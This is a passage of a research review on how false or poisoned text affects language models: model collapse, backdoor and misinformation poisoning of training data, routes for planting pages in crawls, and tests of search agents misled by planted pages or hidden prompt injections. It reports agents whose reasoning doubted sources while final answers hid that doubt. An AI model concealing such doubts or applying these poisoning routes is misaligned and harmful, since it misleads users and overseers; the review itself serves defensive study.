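Suppose half the pages about Harrowmere Bridge consistently give 1931 as its opening year, half consistently give 1913, and the two groups are otherwise equally plausible. If these pages would be equally likely to exist whichever year is correct, then under Bayes' rule they leave the original odds unchanged. A program that sees only the pages receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer and will be wrong in one of them. A better weighting scheme cannot help, because its weights also come from those pages.

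*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a limit on learning the quality of items from people's ratings. If fewer than half the raters are honest, dishonest raters can give the same pattern of ratings to different items. Nobody can then tell from the ratings alone which raters are honest, so the person running the study has to rate some of the items too.

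The same limit applies to estimating each source's accuracy from its answers. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), this is possible only up to a relabelling of the answers. On yes-or-no questions, three independent sources that are each right 80% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as three that are each wrong 80% of the time, with all the true answers reversed. Truth discovery methods usually rule out the reversed case by assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) calls it fairly standard to assume that honest sources make mistakes independently and do better than chance. That is reasonable for many ordinary websites, but copying breaks the independence, and coordinated false pages can outnumber honest ones.

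A small amount of trusted information can be enough to choose between competing answers. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study datasets in which only a minority of points may be genuine. They show that a program can often produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Choosing among *m* candidates then takes roughly log *m* verified points. In the rating problem, if 20% of raters are reliable, at most five separate groups can be that large, and a modest number of checks is enough to tell which group to trust. The number of checks does not grow with the total number of items.

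*Knowledge-Based Trust* tested setting each site's initial accuracy by comparing its records with Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of starting every site at 80%. This reduced the average squared error of the main method's truth estimates from 0.105 to 0.054. Part of that gain may just reflect agreement with Freebase, which also supplied much of the answer key used to measure the error.

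For Harrowmere Bridge, the trusted information could be a plaque, the council's construction records or a scan of a 1931 newspaper. The scan could even come from the web, provided the system has a reason to trust it that does not depend on counting pages. But the rating result by Steinhardt and colleagues guarantees only the average quality of the selected items, so the selection could still include a source that is accurate about almost everything but wrong about this bridge.

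### When models learn from other models' output

Language models also copy from earlier generations when they train on web pages those generations wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, argue that this leads to model collapse. A model first loses information about rare cases (the tails of the distribution). Later generations resemble the original data very little and often have much less variety.

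A model trained on another model's output can lose rare facts even if training perfectly copies whatever is in the sample. Suppose a fact makes up one in a million statements that a model would write, and its successor trains on a million of them. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If the successor has no other source, the fact is lost permanently, because later models learn only from what remains. Imperfect training adds errors, because a model may be unable to represent the data exactly or may fail to find the best fit.

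If this process continues indefinitely with samples of a fixed size, only one answer survives. The probability that an answer survives equals its initial share. Suppose 70% of statements about Harrowmere Bridge give 1931 and 30% give 1913. After enough generations, there is a 70% chance that every statement gives 1931 and a 30% chance that every statement gives 1913. Recycling removes the disagreement that might have alerted somebody to the problem, although on average it does not favour the false date.

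Shumailov and colleagues also proved that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a sample and drawing the next sample from the fitted curve shrinks the curve's width to zero with probability 1, while its average distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that this distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts at random, not because the tails are lost.

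The growing average is also a poor guide to a typical chain of models, because a few extreme chains pull it up. As the curve narrows, the drift shrinks, and in almost every chain the centre eventually settles. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by what happens in a single chain, since developers cannot afford to train many and average them. By that standard, the loss of variety is the more relevant part of the theorem.

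In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia text. They further trained the model on the real text, had it generate a replacement of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The first model scored 34 on real text. Later models scored 20 to 28 points worse when none of the original text was kept, but only slightly worse when a random 10% of it was included at each generation. Some later models also produced text that the first would never have written, so recycling can introduce new errors as well as erase rare facts.

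This experiment differs from commercial pretraining in several ways. Each model began from a copy that had already learned from a large body of text, and the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which tends to reduce variety. But a larger model would not necessarily prevent collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier studies in which increasing model and dataset size made collapse worse.

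### The reply to model collapse

The main objection is that new web text does not delete old text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two cases, one where new model output replaces the data at each generation and one where it is added to all the earlier data. They found that adding it kept the error from growing without limit.

The mathematical argument concerns linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If every generation replaces the data, each adds a similar amount of error, so the total error after 50 generations is about 50 times the first model's. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data so far and contributes about a hundredth as much squared error as the first. The total error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.65,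 even though the share of real data keeps shrinking. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the analysis to inputs that change between generations and shows that the result holds for almost every individual chain, not just on average.

Archives such as Common Crawl keep old pages as new ones are added, so accumulation is a realistic assumption, and current web text is far from entirely synthetic. But developers filter the archive before training, and when they remove near-copies, they can end up keeping an AI-edited version instead of the older human-written page. Linear regression also has a fixed number of quantities to learn, whereas a model trained on the web has to learn millions of separate facts, many of which appear only once. It can lose many of these facts while its average error stays small.

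Researchers still disagree about collapse, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under some, any loss of performance is collapse. Under others, the error must grow without limit, or the model must lose variety or rare cases. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against it. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic predictions rely mostly on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting all earlier data, but that the threat to rare cases is real. Schaeffer also co-wrote the 2024 reply, so their review is not neutral.

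The findings themselves also differ. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that accumulating data keeps the error bounded, and other work arguing that it only delays collapse or that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes findings on training with both kinds of data that range from significant harm from a small synthetic share to no collapse.

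Results from 2026 suggest that the amount of real data is critical, but they do not agree on a safe minimum. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable if synthetic data completely replace real data, and finds that keeping even 1% real data leads to qualitatively different behaviour. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which errors still accumulated when 10% of the data in each round was fresh and real. These findings are compatible, because an error that eventually stops growing can still be large. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that stability also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the sample size changes, so there is unlikely to be a single safe percentage.

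Any harm would probably affect some languages and subjects more than others. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that model collapse threatens communities whose languages have little text available. A subject with few human-written pages, such as a minor bridge, is vulnerable for the same reason, even if models continue to improve overall.

The experiments on both sides of this dispute mainly test how closely a model matches its original data, and those data can be wrong. If the original web text gives 1913, keeping that text preserves the tourist office's mistake.

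### Repeated rewriting

A system with persistent memory may also recycle its own text on a smaller scale, by consolidating a note through rewriting the previous version. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of damaging a note and nothing repairs the damage. After *k* rewrites, the expected share of intact notes is 0.98^*k*, which falls below half after 35 rewrites and to about 36% after 50. Keeping 90% intact after 50 rewrites would require a damage rate of about 0.2% per rewrite.

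The 2% is only an illustration, and a constant rate is unlikely. Some notes are harder to preserve than others, particularly those with numbers, exceptions or dates. If half the notes are never damaged and the other half have a 4% chance of damage at each rewrite, the average chance is still 2% at the start, but 56% of all notes survive 50 rewrites. Fewer notes can survive than at a constant 2% if one error makes others more likely, or if the system merges a damaged note with sound ones.

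If each rewrite damages 2% of a system's intact notes and repairs 10% of the damaged ones, the intact share levels off at about 83% instead of falling towards zero, as it would without repairs. "Intact" means only that a note still matches its first version, so an unchanged note of the 1913 date counts as intact. A system can avoid accumulating damage if it keeps the first version and always rewrites from that. With the same 2% chance of damage, 98% of its current notes would then be intact, whether it had rewritten them once or 50 times.

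## Experiments that train models on false or poisoned documents

Many training experiments imitate an attacker who publishes documents where a crawler will collect them, to change what a model does or says. These are called poisoned documents. The tourist office meant no harm, but the training program processes an honest mistake the same way as a planted one.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard setting was about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the smallest models trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller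 sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when the trigger is present.

With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work in any model, but with 250 it worked reliably at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by the increase in the output's perplexity. An increase of 50 already means visibly worse text, and by the end of training the increase was above 200.

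The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

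Smaller experiments gave the same result for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. They also further trained a finished chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply after a trigger with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

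### From gibberish to false beliefs

None of these backdoors gave a model a false belief. A model that produces gibberish after a trigger phrase will give the same date for Harrowmere Bridge as it would have without the backdoor.

There is good reason to doubt that 250 documents would be enough to change a model's answer about a well-known fact. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict the poisoned documents. But a huge number of accurate pages contradict a false claim about the Eiffel Tower, and a larger training set contains more of them.

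For an obscure subject such as Harrowmere Bridge, however, a crawl ten times as large may add no new pages, so a handful of pages that wrongly give 1913 could outweigh the accurate ones at any scale. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and the experiment did not test it. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern it found holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

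In a more direct test, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical claims in a popular training dataset. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency, says that even a small amount of this misinformation could produce models that endanger patients. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data and raised the number of harmful completions by 4.8%. The researchers used adversarial prompts, so this figure does not measure how often an ordinary patient would get a harmful answer.

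The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. A benchmark can detect an error only on a subject it covers, and a few bad answers barely change an average over many questions. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports a similar result with a different method. The researchers edited 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and the model still performed about as well on other biomedical tasks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of how hospitals should manage these systems, concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence that a model is safe.

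Alber and colleagues also built a screen that uses biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and about four in five of the responses it flagged were harmful. If harmful responses are rarer in everyday use than in the test, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. The screen also requires a reliable database, which exists for medicine but probably not for subjects such as minor bridges.

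### Share or number?

The medical result is expressed as a percentage of training tokens, while Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents matters. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, 0.001% is 100 million tokens. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, less than a two-hundredth of that. An attacker would therefore need far more text to plant false claims in a model of this size if success depends on the percentage rather than the number of documents.

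In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that contained traces of planted comments. The comments favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They expressed slanted opinions rather than false facts, although some supported those opinions with dubious claims, such as that most top cargo airlines fly only Boeing aircraft.

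The researchers then checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without planted comments preferred the promoted company 52% to 55% of the time. When comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, this rate rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 points in the largest. Although the share was the same, the largest model had seen 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest.

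Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per weight, so readers can convert the reported percentages into numbers of tokens and compare models trained on similar amounts of planted text.

| Planted tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 280,000 | 65 million weights: +9.5 points | 709 million weights: +11.1 points |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | 150 million weights: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion weights: +11.2 points |
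| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million weights: +18.6 points | 709 million weights: +17.6 points |

Overall, the effect follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than their share of the training data, although the middle row fits this pattern less well than the others. This result extends the finding of Souly and colleagues from gibberish to opinions, at least in small models. Neither team varied the number of accurate or opposing pages on the same subject, so how such pages change the effect remains untested.

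### What later training removes

Most of the slant disappeared when Graf and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions, using examples with no planted content. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the slant and the largest kept less than 15%. Comments written as plain text, without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", left no measurable effect in the largest model.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this question as inconclusive. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived in models with up to 7 billion weights. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, but its backdoors were not introduced during pretraining.

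A backdoor may last longer than an opinion because post-training examples never contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to stop responding to it. They do contain ordinary questions and balanced answers, which could weaken a preference for Citroën. Extra clean text can also fail to remove a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, it weakened the German backdoor slowly and at varying rates. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples had little effect on their own but created a hidden backdoor in models with 4 and 8 billion weights when combined with clean, contrasting examples.

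The effect of post-training on a wrong date is harder to predict. Instruction examples are unlikely to mention Harrowmere Bridge, so they would neither correct the date nor directly reinforce it. They might teach the model to say that it is unsure.

### How altered pages enter a dataset

In all these experiments, the researchers put the documents directly into the training set, but an attacker on the open web would first have to get them collected for training. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined two ways an attacker could have done this.

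One possible attack targets image collections distributed as lists of web addresses. Users have to download the images themselves, and by then some of the domain names have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what is downloaded from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two collections, each with at least 400 million images. They bought some expired domains to count download requests but served no altered images, and they found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. The estimate does not apply to text from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves.

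The other involved Wikipedia, whose editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Many training sets use snapshots that Wikipedia produces on a regular schedule. If a snapshot captures a false edit before editors revert it, the falsehood stays in the snapshot. From past snapshots and corrections, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have affected 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. The median across the language editions they studied was 8.2%.

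Carlini and colleagues reported both problems before publication. Six of the image collections now come with a digital fingerprint for each image, which lets a downloader reject files that have changed, but this also rejects files with harmless changes. In one older collection, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking articles in random order or waiting for corrections before completing a snapshot. They had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, because no trusted version of the web exists to compare it with.

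### From comment section to training set

Graf and colleagues studied a more ordinary way to plant text, through the comment sections of other people's websites. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that a planted comment reaches a training set. They worked with archived Common Crawl pages rather than live sites, replacing real comments with their own text and running the pages through processing steps developed for Olmo 3's training data.

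| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps | about 0.13% |

Each percentage applies to what remained after the previous step. The total of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same training collection, which is 0.067%. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 crawled pages, most of which have no comment section, to get 250 into the training set.

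The estimate is probably too high for real websites. It assumes that every comment section accepts the planted comment and that no moderator deletes it before the crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues found, in a larger count of pages with comment systems, that only about 23% allowed comments without an account. The estimate also covers only one set of filters, and other developers use different ones.

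Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in archived pages but no text advertisements, because the advertising appears only after a browser runs the page's code. They also found no usable text from advertisers when they loaded pages in a browser.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this step with GPT-4o mini, strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, but planted opinions survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore remove most gibberish of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, but preserve many fluent claims. A sentence that gives 1913 as the opening date would presumably keep that date.

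### Filters check form, not truth

Some opponents of AI already serve false text to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied three of their tools in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). One, Poison Fountain, supplies readable text and computer code with deliberate errors. The other two are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages.

Three researchers checked a sample of Poison Fountain's output by hand. Of 158 text documents, 41.8% contained a fabricated fact. One baseball report, for example, was about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. The researchers then ran a larger sample through three public sets of filters, which kept 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of the documents.

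These rates differ because the filters have different rules about form. Most of the rejected text broke a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and real technical documentation broke it even more often. The strictest filters also rejected nearly all ordinary web pages. When Zhang and colleagues tested that pipeline's quality classifier separately, it passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages.

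Filters for computer code did no better. They kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. About two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code contained errors before filtering, and about the same share did afterward. Whether tarpit-style pages passed depended more on their punctuation than on whether they made sense. One set of filters kept 91.9% of the pages when their paragraphs ended with a full stop and 16.4% when they did not.

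Graf and colleagues saw the same weakness in their own tests, where a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia easily passed the quality filter.

Asking a language model to look for factual errors is not yet a simple solution for developers. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

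Little of this material has turned up in training sets so far. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of the sites that serve it, but Zhang and colleagues found only one tarpit page among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used training collection. They did not test whether such pages change a model's answers.

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

False pages would do less damage if a model learned during training that some sources are more reliable than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using an artificial task. They made up names for famous people and trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions that linked each name to a person. A random string before each definition served as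 a source label.

Definitions with one label agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while definitions with the other label contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each label, without questions and answers that could confirm or refute them. The model absorbed more from the new definitions with the previously reliable label, even though the training method was standard and nobody had told it to favor them.

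The effect was small, and in this task it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. The researchers could not explain why, in one test, the model learned more from a new label than from the one that had proved reliable.

A source's good reputation can also make a model more likely to absorb its errors. When a label was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false definitions with that label more than the true definitions with the unreliable label. If real pretraining works the same way, a wrong date from a usually accurate tourist office could do more harm than one from a careless travel blog.

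A model can learn this way only if the text includes something that identifies the source. Extraction programs aim to keep a page's main text, so a developer who wants the model to see the web address may have to add it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a related 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which putting a fixed string in front of useful documents made a model better at answering questions about them. In that experiment, "useful" depended on how often documents covered a subject, not on whether they were true.

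Source labels do not show a model what is true, either. In the made-up-names experiment, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. Websites that repeat a popular misconception also agree with one another, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this could lead a model to trust them. Truth discovery methods have the same problem when they ignore copying.

### From laboratory models to commercial ones

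The largest models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of training data, far less than a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). It is unclear which way the results would change at a larger scale. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could make them easier to poison. But their training data also includes more text that may contradict a false claim, and their developers use much more post-training than Graf and colleagues did.

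Commercial developers also keep most of their filters secret. HalfLife shows what one public set of filters would let through, but OpenAI or Google may remove comment sections, or collect pages that Common Crawl doesn't.

Researchers outside AI companies cannot train a frontier model with and without 250 particular pages and compare the results, so they usually have to infer the pages' effect from the model's answers. Investigators were able to trace the error "vegetative electron microscopy", but they could not determine from it how many copies of a mistake it takes for a commercial model to learn it.

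Even a complete record of a model's training would not be enough to determine how often its users get false answers, because many commercial products also search the web and may retrieve a page that contradicts what the model learned.

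## Controlled tests of agents that search the web

A search agent can read a page soon after it appears online, so a false claim can reach an answer without passing through the filters and later training that shape what a model learns. To test this risk, researchers put a known falsehood in an agent's search results and count the answers that repeat it.

These experiments all start with the false page already in the search results. If 1% of searches returned such a page and agents adopted its false claim half the time, about 0.5% of answers would repeat it.

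Doubtful sources are not rare in real searches. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed 187 answers based on web searches and flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of them. In total, they flagged about 10% of the cited sources. A generally untrustworthy source can still be right on the point in question.

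### One false article in an invented world

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small invented webs so that models could not answer from memory. They used GPT-5 to write 15,476 articles for 77 websites, 43% of which were unreliable by design. They removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions. They gave agents up to 100 rounds of searching and reading for each question, warned them that some sources were unreliable, and told them to compare several.

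Each agent answered every question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one extra article at the top of its first list of results. The extra article made a detailed false claim. For example, one question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. Four ordinary articles gave the figure as $2.5 million, but the extra article gave it as $8.7 million, cited a study that doesn't exist and claimed that the lower figure came from an early draft of the law.

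| Model | Accuracy with ordinary results | Accuracy with the false article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models got almost every question wrong in both conditions, so their results provide little evidence about the article's effect. For the other models, Shah and Ozgur report accuracy but not how often agents repeated the planted claim, so some of the lost accuracy may come from other wrong answers.

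The agents did not search much more when the sources conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page views per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the planted false article. Some runs ended after the agent had read only the false article. In others, GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

The agents also had to state how confident they were. Their confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so their calibration became much worse. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and gave the false fine as its answer with 90% confidence.

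People who used the same search tool got 98% of the questions right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. This shows that the questions were answerable, and Shah and Ozgur claim no more than that. The sample was only 50 questions from one of the four worlds. The participants knew that the world was invented. They also apparently answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time.

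### Five kinds of manipulation

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* that PoisonedRAG (2025) showed that a few passages planted in a document collection could make a model repeat misinformation chosen by an attacker. Their own experiment, SearchGEO, uses real Google results to study the recommendations that an agent bases on the open web.

The 44 questions covered health, finance, law and consumer technology, including one about supplements for type 2 diabetes. For each question, the researchers invented a product or service and fabricated pages in its favour. Thirteen models answered every question once with clean search results and six times with manipulated ones, for 308 cases per model. With clean results, no model recommended any of the invented products or services.

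The researchers tried five kinds of manipulation, one of them in two versions.

| What the researchers changed | Mean adoption rate | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text with false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary for a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
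| Three agreeing pages of different kinds | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection, almost never worked. Misleading pages that anyone could read did far more damage.

Across all manipulated cases, the adoption rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The more resistant models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4-mini, with an adoption rate of 0.8%, searched 1.36 times per question and seems to have relied mostly on what it already knew. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.90 times per question and had an adoption rate of 9.1%, so more searching did not guarantee more resistance.

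A planted page can also influence an answer that does not recommend the product. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved towards the false claim, compared with the same model's answer from clean results. When the planted pages cited one another, 15.0% of the answers that did not adopt the claim still moved noticeably towards it. The figure was about 2.6% for hidden text, which hardly ever succeeded, so a small part of this movement may be ordinary variation between runs.

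### False conclusions in research reports

A research agent does more work than a chatbot that answers from one or two searches, so it has more chances to notice a false claim or lose track of where a claim came from. Zhu and colleagues tested this with MisKnow-Agent, a system that writes misleading documents for 100 research tasks. They ran two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, and tested Google's Gemini Deep Research.

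Each task had one false conclusion, which the researchers checked by hand against authoritative sources. For a task about simulating catalysts, the planted documents promoted a software setting that doesn't exist and claimed that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it.

Without planted documents, none of the open-source agents' reports reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted it. The researchers then used up to three documents per task and varied one feature at a time.

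| Feature | Mean adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Apparent publisher | 61.0% for high authority, 57.7% for medium, 46.2% for low |
| Style | 61.0% for papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news, 37.5% for social media posts |
| Time of arrival | 40.5% at the first search, 44.2% during research, 85.5% just before the report |

The researchers changed only the publisher's name and web address, so the quality of the writing does not explain the effect of authority. The effect of style is harder to interpret, because a social media post is much shorter than a paper and so also gives the agent less apparent evidence.

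Documents that arrived just before the agent wrote its report misled it most, probably because it had no searches left to find something better. These documents were also certain to reach the agent, whereas those introduced during research had to match one of its searches. When the documents appeared at the first search, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion much less often than DeerFlow (27.7% against 53.3%), but this advantage disappeared when they arrived at the end (87.7% against 83.3%).

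The models could recognise these documents as misleading when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools all classified it as misleading, and those five included the three models that later ran the research agents. An inability to check the claims therefore does not fully explain why the agents failed in the main experiment.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

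In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the researchers altered the existing search results instead of adding a false page. They used 418 questions from FreshQA, a collection that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. When an agent searched, another model rewrote the relevant results to remove the right answer and give a fixed wrong one. Searching again produced more altered results, as if every page about Harrowmere Bridge gave 1913.

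Across 14 models, the mean adoption rate was 68.0% for plausible wrong answers, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and 36.9% for invented names and absurd numbers. Even answers that belonged to unrelated questions, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, had a rate of 12.6%.

Some of this behaviour is sensible, because an agent should often trust several recent pages over its own memory. The models adopted the wrong answer most often for facts that change quickly (76.6% of the time), but they still did so 59.7% of the time for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered Albert II after reading the altered results. On questions that a model had answered correctly without searching, it switched to the plausible wrong answer 56.4% of the time.

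Four more powerful models answered a sample of 90 questions. Their adoption rates were 48.9% for Grok 4.6, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, provide the full text of their reasoning, which often contained doubts that their final answers left out. When the larger model gave the plausible wrong answer, its reasoning expressed doubt about the search results 59.3% of the time and mentioned the correct answer 28.5% of the time, but none of these 670 final answers warned the user. The smaller model gave one warning in 731 such answers, although its reasoning expressed doubt about the results about half the time.

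Across all three kinds of wrong answer, 5.3% of the responses that adopted a wrong answer included a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, gave three-quarters of those warnings, and without it the rate was about 1.4%. A user who sees only the final response would usually not know that the agent had found a conflict.

### Why the adoption rates differ

GPT-5.4-mini resisted almost every false recommendation in Chen and colleagues' experiment but adopted 72.0% of the plausible wrong answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Other models show similar gaps between experiments.

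The *DRNOISE* experiment (2026) used 100 questions that an agent can answer only by combining business records. One asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. When the researchers added a short summary that gave a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without it.

The table compares models that appear in more than one experiment. For Chen and colleagues, it averages only the three manipulations that used visible misleading pages, because the other experiments did not test hidden text or false search summaries. For *DRNOISE*, it counts only questions that the model had answered correctly before the summary was added.

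| Model | Chen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | *DRNOISE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.5% | 72.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 12.9% | 83.4% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.4% | 61.4% | – | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.4% | – | 60% to 65% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.5% | – | – | 72.6% |

Differences between model generations cannot explain these gaps, because each row shows results for a single model. They may partly explain the very poor results in *Synthetic Web*, which tested models from 2024 and 2025. But even GPT-5's accuracy in that study fell to 28% of its ordinary level with the false article, compared with 14% for the older GPT-4o.

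Differences in judging don't explain the gaps either. Chen and colleagues counted a recommendation even if the answer added a caution such as "consult a professional", whereas Yang and colleagues did not count an answer that gave both the true and the false value without choosing. A stricter rule would make the lowest rates in the table even lower. Zhu and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of 300 reports, and Yang and colleagues reported 98.5% agreement on 200 answers.

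The agent framework, meaning the program that runs a model's searches and passes it the results, has a moderate effect, too small to explain the gap between 1.5% and 72.0%. With the same model, DeerFlow's adoption rate was 5 to 21 points higher than WebThinker's. The difference was largest with Intern-S1-Pro, and most of it arose because DeerFlow retrieved a planted document in 94% of tasks and WebThinker in only 72%. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 lost 66 points of accuracy in a simple search loop and 48 in a research framework called MiroFlow, although its accuracy in MiroFlow was also lower to begin with.

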